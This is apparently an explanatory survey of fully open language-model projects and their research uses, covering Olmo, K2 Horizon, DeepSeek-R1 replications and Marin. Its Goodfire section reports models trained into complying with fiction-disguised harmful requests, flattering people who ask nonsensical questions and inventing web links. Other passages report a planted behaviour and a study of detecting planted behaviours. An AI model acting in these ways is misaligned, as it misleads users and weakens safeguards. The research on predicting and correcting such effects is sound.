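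Ai2 changed the design in March 2026. *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* describes a model that combines the usual transformer, which compares each token to earlier ones, and a linear recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of the text. Ai2 (2026) reported that the model matched Olmo 3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, after training on 49% fewer tokens.

Olmicro, released on 30 November 2026, applies the hybrid design to a suite like Pythia. Its five models range from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters and share an architecture and training recipe. Ai2 said that Pythia had been very useful but that language models had changed substantially since 2023. Ai2 released checkpoints from throughout training, along with code, logs, test results and some shorter experiments with the architecture. Researchers can start from any checkpoint and try a different recipe.

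### Tracing answers to training text

Ai2 also built tools for searching Olmo's training data. One of them, OlmoTrace, searches that data for exact phrases from a model's answer. The programmer Simon Willison described using it on Ai2's public website, where anyone can enter a prompt and ask for the matches. A match proves that the phrase was in the training data, but not that the model's answer came from that document, since a common phrase may appear in thousands of others and a model can also learn a fact from text that words it differently.

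Researchers have used the same data for more careful work. Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026) reports a study by Kaijie Mo of the University of Texas at Austin and colleagues. Many drug names have an ending, such as "-olol", that indicates the drug's class, so a model can guess what a drug does without knowing anything about it. The team replaced the ending, the rest of the name or both with meaningless syllables to see how Olmo 3's answers changed. For 51% to 59% of the drugs, depending on the test format, the model answered much as it did for an invented name. For another 12% to 18%, it seemed to rely on the ending.

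Anyone who can query a model could do that much. But Mo's team could also count how often each drug appeared in the training text, and they found that the model relied more on the ending for drugs that appeared rarely.

Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty of Georgia Tech tried to show a causal link between Olmo 3's training data and its test answers. According to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack to trace* (2026), they sampled about 5.7 million of the 1.26 billion documents in the training data and estimated how much each had influenced the model's answers on four tests. Stories, customer-support exchanges and other writing about people had an unusually large influence on SocialIQA, a test of social reasoning. When the researchers made the model "unlearn" the most influential literary documents, its SocialIQA score fell further than when it unlearned literary documents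 picked at random.

Checkpoints also let researchers study when a model learns particular skills. Ai2 reports that another team used Olmo's checkpoints to track mathematical skills during training and found that the skills tended to appear in roughly the order schools teach them, with arithmetic before algebra, even though the training text was in a jumbled order.

### Predicting a lost safeguard

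Researchers at Goodfire, a company that sells tools for understanding models, used Ai2's data to predict, before training a model, what it would learn. They studied preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Dolci, the dataset behind Olmo 3, has about 260,000 such pairs. The usual method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes a model more likely to write the chosen response and less likely to write the rejected one.

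The trouble is that the two responses usually differ in several ways at once. A chosen response may be more accurate but also longer and full of bold type. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, start from a standard result about the ideal outcome of such training:

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

The left side is the trained model's probability of giving response *y* to prompt *x*, and π₀ is the same probability before training. The reward *r* reflects the preferences, and a larger β keeps the trained model closer to the original. If the reward is a sum of separate parts, such as one for accuracy and one for bold type, each part raises or lowers the probability independently. Any feature that is regularly more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones should therefore become more common in the model's responses, whether or not the developers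 wanted it.

To find those differences, the researchers took four steps:

1. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci's example responses and ran both halves of every preference pair through it.
2. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates a model's internal activity into many distinct features, to record which features each response activated. A feature might correspond to a topic, a style or a refusal. They grouped features that tended to occur together.
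3. They sorted the pairs by subject, ignoring which response was the chosen one.
4. For each subject and each group of features, they calculated how much more often the features appeared in chosen than in rejected responses, then subtracted the same figure for all other subjects.

A large negative result for refusals on a subject would predict that training will make the model refuse less often on that subject. The subtraction in the last step removes differences found across the whole dataset, such as chosen responses being longer.

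The researchers then ran the preference training and compared the model's responses before and after. Their predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much each group of features changed (R² = 0.9). A second version of the method, based on how the model would respond to particular kinds of prompt, accounted for only 58%. Many of those kinds of prompt made up about 0.1% of the data, probably too little to change the model noticeably.

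One prediction was that the model would become less safe. Some of Dolci's prompts disguise a harmful request as fiction, and for a number of these the chosen response complies while the rejected one refuses. After training, the model complied with more harmful requests on standard safety tests. Bhalla and colleagues found the same change in Olmo-3-7B, Olmo-3.1-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, although Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* notes that Llama-3.1-70B used an older Ai2 dataset. The trained models also refused fewer harmless requests, so part of the change was a general shift towards compliance, some of which users would welcome.

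The remedy that worked most consistently was to correct the reward:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ × s(x, y)

Here *s* measures how strongly a response shows an unwanted concept, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Reversing the sign encourages a concept instead. With this correction the models refused more harmful requests and kept much of their improvement in general ability.

The method also uncovered behaviour that nobody would have thought to test for. One cluster of prompts asked for fan fiction in which characters break wind in a pond and kill the fish, and training on Dolci had led the model to write it enthusiastically. From other clusters, the model learned to flatter people who asked nonsensical physics questions, or to invent web links on sensitive subjects. These behaviours were much harder to fix. Of the four such behaviours that the researchers tried to reduce, only the invented links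 fell by a statistically reliable amount. Filtering the fan fiction out of the preference data didn't stop the model from learning to write it, perhaps because the earlier fine-tuning data contained a much larger cluster of it.

The 90% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers drew their test prompts from Dolci and used the same kind of features to make and check the predictions. The safety finding is stronger because it rests on outside tests. The researchers also planted a behaviour by rewriting 5% of the training examples to mention goblins. The model then mentioned goblins in about half its responses to unrelated prompts, and the corrections sharply reduced this. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the results because it is building the method into a product.

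*Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* gives a reason to be cautious about tracing behaviour to individual training examples. The researchers scored 25,000 of Olmo 3's fine-tuning examples by how likely each was to teach a given behaviour, removed the highest-scoring ones and retrained the model. Many behaviours came back even when the model was trained only on coding or reasoning examples. The researchers' best guess was that almost any fine-tuning makes a model act like an assistant, which brings those behaviours with it. Refusal was the main exception, which fits with Goodfire having more success with safeguards than with flattery.

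Ai2 (2026) presents the Goodfire study as showing why fully open models matter. Leon Bergen, one of the study's lead researchers, told Ai2 that his team could change one component and measure the effect against the official Olmo checkpoints. The study needed public preference data but depended much less on public pretraining data, because most of the experiments used Llama.

### LLM360 and K2 Horizon

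The largest models in this tradition come from Abu Dhabi. LLM360, a project associated with the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), has published models with their training records since 2023. In December 2025 it released a 70-billion-parameter version of its K2 model, along with training data and code.

K2 Horizon followed on 3 September 2026, with six models from 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters. The largest is a mixture-of-experts model with 23 billion active parameters. MBZUAI (2026) called K2 Horizon the largest fully open release in AI history and said every model came with its weights, code, training data and methodology. The models and code are licensed under Apache 2.0.

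The descriptions that MBZUAI published alongside the models, however, show that the larger ones were less fully released. According to MBZUAI's *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8*, only the final checkpoint of the flagship was available, and the training data, training code and intermediate checkpoints would come later. MBZUAI's *K2 Horizon MoVA 36B A4B* says the same materials would come later for a smaller mixture-of-experts model. The 32-billion-parameter model was unfinished, and MBZUAI's *K2 Horizon 32B FP8* offers a checkpoint from the first stage of its final training. Of these descriptions, only *K2 Horizon 7B GGUF*, which covers a smaller model, describes intermediate checkpoints as already released.

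At launch, the three largest models were open-weight rather than fully open. MBZUAI may well have kept its promise since, but until it did, nobody could use the flagship for the kind of work that Pythia and Olmo allow. MBZUAI claims that the flagship matches or beats open-weight models up to 2.6 times its size, for example, but nobody could check whether test questions in its training data explained those results.

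### From small models to frontier ones

Stanford HAI's *Open weight models aren't enough* argues that science needs more than downloadable weights. The studies of Pythia and Olmo support this for research into what causes a model's behaviour. With weights alone, researchers can observe that a model answers questions about a drug poorly or repeats a stereotype, and can often locate the internal features responsible. To find out why, they need to know what was in the training data, and preferably to change it and retrain the model.

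Adding training to a finished open-weight model is a poor substitute for altering its original training. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) tested how easily interpretability tools detect a behaviour that researchers have planted in a model. The researchers could plant the behaviour in Olmo by altering the original post-training, but in Google's open-weight Gemma they could only add another phase of training at the end. The results depended strongly on how the behaviour was planted, so a tool that detects behaviour planted in an added phase may miss behaviour that a model learned in ordinary training.

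It is much less clear that findings about small models apply to the most capable ones. Biderman and colleagues tested whether Pythia models answer questions more accurately when the relevant terms appear more often in the training data. In models with 2.8 billion parameters or more, the link appeared about 45% of the way through training. It was largely absent from the smaller models, which were mostly too weak to answer the questions at all. Someone who had studied only the smaller models would have concluded that frequency hardly mattered. Olmicro's largest model has just under 2.8 billion parameters, although newer training methods may well make such effects appear earlier.

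Goodfire's safety result held in models from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, which is better evidence that findings carry over. But the result concerns the effects of one dataset, Dolci, and closed labs use their own preference data. Their models may not share the weakness for fictional framing linked to Dolci, and may have other weaknesses that nobody outside those labs has looked for.

The most informative experiments also take more computation on larger models. Repeating the last 7% of training for Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model takes about 8.7 × 10²⁰ operations. Doing the same for OLMo 2 32B would take about 8 × 10²², more than all of GPT-NeoX-20B's training. K2 Horizon's range of sizes could eventually help researchers test whether findings hold in models of up to 375 billion parameters. But its models do not all share one design as Pythia's do, so it would be harder to separate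 the effects of size from those of architecture.

The methods should apply more widely than the findings. A closed lab could already run Goodfire's analysis on its own preference data, and large companies have used influence estimates like those from Georgia Tech before. Outsiders would still have to trust the company's account of the results.

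## Reproducing reasoning models in public, 2025 to 2026

By late 2024 closed labs were selling reasoning models, which open groups did not know how to build. These models write out their working, often in thousands of tokens, before giving an answer. With o1, OpenAI showed that this greatly improved results in mathematics and programming, but it kept the training method secret. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as o1, along with a paper on how it had trained the model.

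### What DeepSeek released and withheld

DeepSeek published the weights of R1 and of several smaller models trained on its outputs, but not its datasets or training code. Hugging Face's *Open-R1* (2025), which announced a replication project about a week later, noted that outsiders still did not know how DeepSeek had chosen its training questions, which settings would work for other models, or how much data and computing the method needed. A contributor to the Open Source Initiative's forum argued in the thread *DeepSeek-R1* that R1 did not meet the Open Source AI Definition because the data information and code were missing.

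The method was much clearer. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. It first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, entirely by reinforcement learning, with no example solutions to imitate. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its written reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek built R1 in four stages. AlpacaEval, in the last column below, measures how often a judge prefers a model's responses.

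| Model | Latest training stage | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| R1-Dev1 | Fine-tuning on a few thousand readable solutions | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| R1-Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning questions | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| R1-Dev3 | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general questions | 79.8% | 87.6% |

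R1 was only slightly better than R1-Zero at AIME. The extra stages mainly produced a model that people would want to use.

The current version of the paper also describes the training questions by subject, but not in enough detail to rebuild the dataset. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, which was 1.6 passes through the data according to the paper. That implies about 208,000 different questions, but the paper lists fewer than 90,000 reasoning questions. R1-Zero may have used a larger set than the one listed, but replicators have no way to check.

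### Learning from another model's solutions

The cheaper way to reproduce a reasoning model is distillation, which takes four steps:

1. Collect questions with known answers.
2. Have an existing reasoning model, the teacher, write one or more solutions to each.
3. Discard solutions that reach the wrong answer or are unreadable.
4. Fine-tune a smaller model, the student, to predict the remaining solutions token by token.

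The student learns from every token of the teacher's working, so it gets far more guidance from each solution than a mark of right or wrong would give. DeepSeek used a similar filter to make the 800,000 examples for R1, sampling several solutions to each reasoning question from an earlier checkpoint and keeping the correct ones.

### Learning from checked answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards does not need a teacher model. The model attempts a question several times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. For mathematics, DeepSeek's program compared the final answer with a reference and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, it ran the code against test cases. DeepSeek also rewarded R1-Zero for putting its working and answer in the right places.

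DeepSeek used GRPO, the technique that other developers had found easy to adopt. GRPO scores each answer relative to the other answers to the same question:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of all r) / standard deviation of all r

Here *r* is an answer's reward and *A* is its advantage, which sets how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from that answer. Suppose a model answers "What is 17 × 24?" four times and gets it right once.

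| Sampled answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 408 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 398 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 418 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 308 | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so the correct answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or 1.73.

To see the resulting update, imagine a model with a single adjustable number, θ, that sets its chance of answering correctly to p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)). At the start p is 25%, so θ is about −1.10. Raising θ slightly increases the logarithm of the correct answer's probability at a rate of 1 − p = 0.75, and changes that of a wrong answer at a rate of −p = −0.25. GRPO multiplies each rate by the advantage and takes the average:

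(1.73 × 0.75 + 3 × (−0.58) × (−0.25)) / 4 ≈ 0.43

With a step size of 0.5, θ rises by about 0.22, to −0.88, and the chance of a correct answer rises from 25% to about 29%. A real model has billions of adjustable numbers, and the same calculation determines how each should change. In training R1-Zero, DeepSeek sampled 16 answers per question, or about 5.3 million in total.

GRPO also limits how much training changes the model. Clipping keeps an answer's probability within a set ratio of its old value during an update, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from a reference copy.

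If the four answers had been all right or all wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing. Replicators therefore need questions their own model sometimes gets right, and a set that suits a 671-billion-parameter model may be useless for a small one. Hugging Face's code includes a tool that measures how often a model solves each question and filters the dataset accordingly.

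### Open-R1, OpenThoughts and Olmo 3 Think

Hugging Face planned to reproduce DeepSeek's small distilled models first, then the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, and finally the whole sequence from base model to finished reasoning model. The project page, *Open R1*, marks only the first step as complete.

The team first released 220,000 mathematical solutions written by R1, then 100,000 solutions to competitive programming problems. In May 2025 it released Mixture-of-Thoughts, a set of 350,000 checked solutions in mathematics, coding and science. It used this set to train OpenR1-Distill-7B from a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the same base model DeepSeek used for its 7-billion-parameter student. The table compares the two students and includes three separate measurements of DeepSeek's.

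| Test | OpenR1-Distill-7B | DeepSeek's student, in Hugging Face's comparison | DeepSeek's student, in Hugging Face's re-test | DeepSeek's student, as DeepSeek reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 52.7 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 55.5 |
| MATH-500 | 89.0 | 93.5 | 94.5 | 92.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 52.8 | 52.4 | 50.5 | 49.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 39.4 | 37.4 | 37.4 | 37.6 |

Hugging Face concluded that its model replicated the reasoning abilities of DeepSeek's student. That conclusion is fair except on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, where its model scored 3.8 to 5.5 points lower. Both students scored far below R1, which got 79.8 on AIME and 97.3 on MATH-500.

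Open-R1's lead on AIME means little, because the test has only 30 problems and a model's answers vary between attempts. Hugging Face averaged 64 answers per problem in its re-tests, which keeps the standard deviation from repeated sampling to at most 1.1 points. With four answers, it could be as high as 4.6. DeepSeek said only that it used between four and 64, depending on the test. DeepSeek reported a score of 70.0 for its largest student, which is based on Llama, but Hugging Face measured 63.0. Hugging Face attributed such differences to the number of answers sampled. This is plausible if DeepSeek sampled only a few, but if it sampled 64, a seven-point gap probably has another cause, such as a different prompt or setting.

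OpenThoughts concentrated on the dataset. The group behind it, Open Thoughts, includes researchers from several American universities, LAION and the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany, along with companies such as Bespoke Labs. The group started by comparing ways to assemble reasoning data, and considers OpenThoughts3 its best recipe. With a dataset like this, other groups can skip the first three steps of distillation and fine-tune whichever model they prefer.

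The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think is different because Ai2 also built its base model. It trailed Qwen 3. After releasing it, Ai2 continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs (about 113,000 GPU-hours), repeating questions from the public dataset Dolci-Think-RL. The resulting model, Olmo 3.1, gained more than five points on AIME and more than 20 on IFBench, which tests instruction following.

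Ai2 also released Olmo 3-RL Zero, a 7-billion-parameter model trained publicly with reinforcement learning. None of these projects reproduced R1 itself. Olmo 3-RL Zero comes closest to a public version of the R1-Zero experiment, but it uses a much smaller model and different questions.

### Improvement from random rewards

In 2025 Shao and colleagues found that some models improved even when their rewards were random. If a coin toss decides the rewards in the arithmetic example, the correct answer is as likely to get a positive advantage as any wrong one, so the updates should cancel out on average and leave the model no better at arithmetic. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, almost three-quarters of the 29.1-point gain from correct rewards.

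The same treatment did little for Llama and OLMo 2 models, and made some worse. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and found the same pattern. Random rewards and even rewards for wrong answers clearly helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or harmed it. An instruction-tuned version of the Qwen model gained very little.

One explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards produced steady gains. Random-reward training might therefore have helped the model recall memorised answers.

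*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looked for this recall inside the model and identified layers that seemed to switch it from reasoning to memorised answers. However, it counted questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards. This assumes much of what the study needed to show, since a model that had learned to reason better would also get questions right that it had previously got wrong.

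Another explanation is clipping, which limits how far a training update can push a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20% of the current probability in either direction, and the model already picks a token 90% of the time. An upward push can't reach the limit, because that would require a probability of 108%, but a downward push can reach it at 72%. Clipping therefore cuts off some penalties for the model's most likely tokens but none of the rewards, which strengthens its existing habits. Qwen2.5-Math often writes its working in the style of computer code, which tends to produce correct answers, so strengthening that habit would raise its score.

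*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputed this explanation. It argued that the bias from clipping is too small for a model to learn from, and that random rewards with clipping mostly change how widely a model spreads its choices. It reported gains in models outside the Qwen family and attributed the differences between models to their strength. It also argued that its training data did not overlap with Qwen's, but this doesn't rule out contamination, because Qwen may have been trained on the test questions before the experiment.

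*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) adds evidence that the starting model matters. The study trained two OLMo 2 checkpoints on the same saved answers with the same random rewards, yet the outcomes differed. Because both checkpoints learned from identical answers, the difference cannot be due to a stronger model producing more correct answers for the random rewards to reinforce. The study also found little improvement when the prompts contained only random tokens, with nothing to indicate a task. Random rewards seem to bring out something a model has already learned, though it remains unclear what.

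Clipping probably does not explain R1's gains, because in the first stage of reinforcement learning DeepSeek set the clipping limit so loosely that an answer could become 11 times as likely before reaching it. But the base model still mattered. DeepSeek acknowledged that V3-Base's training text included a large amount of worked reasoning, and concluded that pretrained models already have considerable potential for reasoning.

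A 20-point gain on MATH-500 from training a Qwen model on mathematics shows very little about the training method. Training the same model with random rewards would show how much of the gain depended on checking the answers. Testing other model families would help rule out a quirk of Qwen, and using questions written after the base model's release would help rule out test questions having leaked into its training data.

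The prompt format can also lower a model's starting score. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that Qwen's base models did much worse when researchers wrapped each question in the official chat format. If training then gets the model used to that format, some of the apparent improvement in reasoning is just the model regaining the points it lost to the prompt.

These findings weaken Open-R1's comparison of its student with DeepSeek's less, because both students started from the same Qwen model and any leaked questions would have helped both. But their MATH-500 scores of around 90 are poor evidence of how well either reasons about unfamiliar problems. Olmo is a better starting point for this kind of experiment because researchers can search its training data for the test questions.

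### Whether a distilled copy counts

Open-R1 reproduced DeepSeek's result that a small model can learn to reason from R1's solutions. It didn't test DeepSeek's more important claim that reinforcement learning can produce such reasoning without solutions to copy. The distilled models would have turned out just as well if DeepSeek had misdescribed how it trained R1, so they replicate DeepSeek's own distilled models but not R1.

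A model trained on another model's outputs can still outperform it on some tasks. Hugging Face reported that a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's programming solutions beat R1 on a set of problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. The success of models trained this way also shows that R1's outputs contain much of what another developer needs to train a reasoning model.

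It is hard to say which models are free of distillation. DeepSeek found that some web pages in V3-Base's training data contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so even R1-Zero may have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek said it had not deliberately added such text in the final phase of pretraining.

Closed labs can make distillation harder by hiding a model's reasoning or blocking customers who collect answers in bulk. Neither measure would have stopped Open-R1, because anyone with enough hardware can download R1 and run it privately. Tighter restrictions at closed labs mainly make open groups more dependent on companies that publish weights.

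This dependence may grow. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the Olmo models, reports in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026) that since R1, several leading developers have started to train separate specialist models and then distil them all into one. In this newer form of distillation, the student model generates its own answers and the teacher model scores each token. This usually requires the teacher's probabilities for each token. A group with the teacher's weights can always calculate these, but a closed lab's service may not provide them.

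### No common stock of tasks

DeepSeek's paper concluded that the key to better reasoning was hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough computing power. Open Athena, a non-profit that helps to develop Marin's models, complained in October 2026 that open groups lack all three. Hall (2026), in *There is no posttraining data commons*, pointed out that pretraining could draw on decades of public writing, such as Wikipedia and the pages in Common Crawl, that people had produced for other reasons. Post-training uses tasks rather than documents, and nobody has built up a comparable public stock of tasks.

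A task needs four parts: a world to act in, tools, a goal and a grader that judges the result. For a software task, the world is a program as it stood on a particular day, the tools include a compiler, the goal comes from a reported bug, and the grader is a set of tests. Software developers record all of this better than almost any other profession, but turning their records into usable tasks is still wasteful. Hall illustrates this with SWE-bench, a well-known set of software tasks:

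| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Proposed code changes collected from 12 projects | More than 90,000 |
| Accepted changes with a linked problem report and a changed test | 11,407 |
| Tasks that researchers could still run | 2,294 |

Only about one change in 40 became a task, and many of those were faulty. OpenAI hired 93 programmers to review 1,699 of the tasks, and they marked more than two-thirds for removal. It kept 500 as "Verified", but a later audit found that roughly a sixth of these were also broken. Hall argues that cleaning web text is easier because the text already exists, whereas the information needed for a task may never have been recorded.

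DeepSeek faced the same problem with programming contests, whose websites did not publish their hidden tests. It had an older model write programs to generate new tests, then kept the ones that correct solutions passed and incorrect solutions failed. It left out mathematical proofs because they were too hard to check.

Hall's complaint is too sweeping for mathematics and short programming problems, since Ai2 and Hugging Face have published large sets of these problems. It is much stronger for long tasks that involve using software, because open groups lack this data and companies sell it. Scale's *Off-the-Shelf Frontier Data* offers licences for simulated workplaces built with real business data, and for tasks that take 50 to 100 tool calls. Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, reports that other new labs buy private datasets from brokers, while Marin built its Snowball model without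 them. A lab that bought such data could probably release the model's weights but not the tasks, so outsiders could not repeat its training. Open Thoughts is now building public datasets for this kind of work.

Longer tasks also cost more to run. Lambert cites figures from Microsoft AI showing that a typical attempt at a mathematics or science question took seven minutes, while a typical software engineering attempt took 93 minutes and 249 rounds of action. He compares open groups' position in post-training with their position in pretraining at the start of 2023, when the resources needed were moving out of reach. He thinks the problem can be solved with enough money and commitment.

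## Marin: training a large model in public, 2025 to 2026

David Hall and Percy Liang started Marin at Stanford University in 2024. The project publishes the purpose and settings of an experiment before running it, and for its largest runs it also publishes a forecast of the result. This goes further than EleutherAI, which let anyone read its project channels, and BigScience, which posted updates while BLOOM trained. Between May 2025 and November 2026, Marin went from an 8-billion-parameter model to a 535-billion-parameter one.

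### From an issue to a training curve

A Marin experiment starts as a GitHub issue, a page where someone states a hypothesis and others reply. The experimenter then writes the configuration as code, including the model's size, data and learning rate, and submits it as a pull request, a proposed change to the project's shared code. Anyone can comment before the project accepts it. Once training begins, the program sends its measurements to Weights & Biases, a website that plots them, so outsiders can watch the loss from the first step.

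Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* pairs these issues with their training reports and conclusions. The entry on tokenizer choice, for example, lists issue 524, a report and a one-line conclusion that Llama 3's tokenizer was the best. Because the team opens the issue before it has the result, it can't easily change the question afterwards. The list itself is weaker evidence because people at Marin curate it by hand.

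### Who contributes and who decides

Paid staff do most of the work on Marin. The non-profit Open Athena employs every engineer who works on Marin full-time, according to its *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Hall reported in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026) that the full-time staff had grown from one to ten in about a year. When Marin trained its 32-billion-parameter model in 2025, one person kept the run going on most days, as Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes.

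According to Hall, Larry Dial led the choice of architecture and training recipe for the 535-billion-parameter run and wrote the final specification, Will Held prepared much of the data and the tests, and Isaac Hodes coordinated the work. Hall missed the preparations because he was on holiday and then ill for weeks with chikungunya. He took the team's progress without him as a sign that Marin no longer depended on one person.

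Outsiders have mostly given advice. According to Feuer, Snowball, released in October 2026, was the first model to which researchers outside Open Athena and Stanford made substantial contributions. Harshit Varma of the University of California, Berkeley, fine-tuned it to work better on the command line, and Marianna Nezhurina of the Jülich Supercomputing Centre trained it to correct its mistakes. Both contributions came after pretraining. Marin therefore only partly contradicts the finding by Linåker and his co-authors that participation is narrow before release, since outsiders can watch and criticise a pretraining run but a handful of employees design it.

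### Loss spikes in the 32-billion-parameter run

Marin started training its 8-billion-parameter model without knowing the best recipe, and changed the data and settings along the way. The team's retrospective divides the run into five phases, none of them planned. The team also reports errors, such as using Llama 2's settings for encoding token positions, instead of the intended Llama 3 settings, for the first 2.7 trillion tokens. The finished model still matched or beat Llama 3.1 8B on 16 of 19 tests. However, according to the retrospective, questions from many of these tests appear in common training datasets, a problem that also affects Llama 3.

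One fault appeared during an experimental cooldown, a late phase in which developers gradually lower the learning rate. The training loss crept upwards instead of falling. The team logged the size of each part of the model and found that the final layer, which gives every possible next token a score, was growing without limit. It added a small penalty, known as z-loss:

penalty = 10⁻⁴ × (log Σ exp(sᵢ))²

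Here *s* is the score of each possible token, so the penalty grows when the scores drift far from their normal range. The loss then fell as expected, and Marin made the penalty standard in later runs.

The 32-billion-parameter model reused most of this recipe and soon showed more loss spikes, or sudden jumps in the loss. Some people who saw the public curve told the team that the run was doomed, while others found the spikes acceptable because the loss recovered each time. Marin's retrospective on this model records a series of attempted repairs:

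| Training step | Attempted repair | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 56,400 | Tighten the limit on the size of each proposed correction to the weights | Spikes continued |
| 72,200 | Limit unusually large updates after the optimiser had calculated them | Spikes continued, perhaps less severely |
| Before 80,000 | Skip abnormal updates entirely, as Ai2 had done with OLMo | Spikes continued |
| 80,000 | Restart with rebuilt optimiser records | Stable for a few thousand steps, then more spikes |
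| 80,000 | Switch to another optimiser, Muon | Loss eventually rose |
| 80,000 | Add QK-Norm and restart from the same weights | Spikes disappeared |

QK-Norm controls the size of a transformer's attention scores. For each token, the model computes two lists of numbers, a query and a key, and QK-Norm rescales both to a controlled size. The model then multiplies one token's query by another's key to get a score, which determines how much weight the second token gets. Without QK-Norm, if training doubles every number in both lists, the score becomes four times as large. Suppose two earlier tokens have scores that differ by 2. The model gives the higher-scoring one e², or about 7.4, times as much weight. If both scores quadruple, the gap grows to 8 and the ratio to about 3,000, so the model in effect ignores the other token. Small changes in the model's parameters can then change its predictions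 abruptly.

The loss recovered from the change after about 10 billion tokens, a small part of the 6.4-trillion-token run. The team also warmed the learning rate up again at the restart, so the effect of the change can't be isolated, but the other two restarts from the same point had failed. Ai2 and Google DeepMind had already reported that QK-Norm prevents spikes. Marin's team knew this but left QK-Norm out because its 8-billion-parameter run and a 70-billion-parameter trial had both been stable, a decision the retrospective attributes to "hubris".

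### A faulty shuffle

The final phase of the same run had a different problem. Near step 190,000, the training loss moved to a new level and stayed there, while the loss on separate test text did not change. Both should have moved if the model had become unstable, so the team concluded that the training program had started drawing on a different kind of text, although nobody had changed the data mixture.

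A training program needs to read its data in a jumbled order, or it may spend many steps in a row on similar documents. Marin's program calculated the order with a formula that needed no stored list:

p(x) = (a × x + b) mod N

*N* is the number of items, *x* is the position in the reading order and *mod N* means the remainder after dividing by *N*. If *a* and *N* have no common factor, the program reads every item exactly once. With N = 10, a = 3 and b = 0, the order is 0, 3, 6, 9, 2, 5, 8, 1, 4, 7. With a = 9 it is 0, 9, 8, 7 and so on, the original order backwards, so an unlucky value of *a* leaves neighbouring documents together.

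Marin replaced the formula with a Feistel network, a method from cryptography. The program writes the position in binary, splits it into a left half *L* and a right half *R*, and repeats this step several times with different keys *k*:

(L, R) → (R, L XOR f(R, k))

XOR compares two binary numbers digit by digit, and *f* scrambles its inputs. Each step is reversible, so no two positions lead to the same item, and neighbouring positions end up far apart.

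In the meantime, the team had also found that a bundle of mathematical training data mistakenly included the answers to GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic problems. Someone had corrected the code that prepared the data, but the cluster was still using a stored copy of the old bundle. The leak unexpectedly lowered the model's score. The standard version of the test marks calculations with special tags, which the leaked copies lacked, so the model gave the tags a very low probability.

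Marin discarded the phase and repeated it from step 160,000 with the new shuffle and different mathematical data. The discarded phase had used about 2.1 × 10²³ operations by the usual rule of thumb, around two-thirds of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

| Base model | Average of 19 tests | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marin 32B, discarded ending | 63.0 | 54.7 | 10.4 | 29.3 |
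| Marin 32B, final | 65.2 | 69.1 | 15.3 | 42.7 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 63.2 | 76.4 | 12.7 | 23.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 65.1 | 82.0 | 25.8 | 17.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 68.1 | 89.3 | 36.3 | 48.8 |

The improvement doesn't show how much the shuffle mattered, because the team also changed the mathematical data and added Python code partway through the repeated phase. The unexplained shift in training loss disappeared, which is better evidence of the shuffle's effect. Marin's final model was ahead of OLMo 2, which the retrospective calls the best open source base model until then, but well behind Alibaba's Qwen in mathematics.

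### How Delphi predicts a large run from small ones

These repairs saved the run, but a project that changes its recipe halfway through can't say beforehand what it will get. Marin built Delphi, a set of models and a training recipe inspired by Pythia, to make large runs predictable. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a compute budget and train several models that use it differently. With 3 × 10²⁰ operations, for example, one Delphi model has 6.7 billion parameters and trained on 7 billion tokens. A model half that size could train on 14 billion tokens for the same cost.
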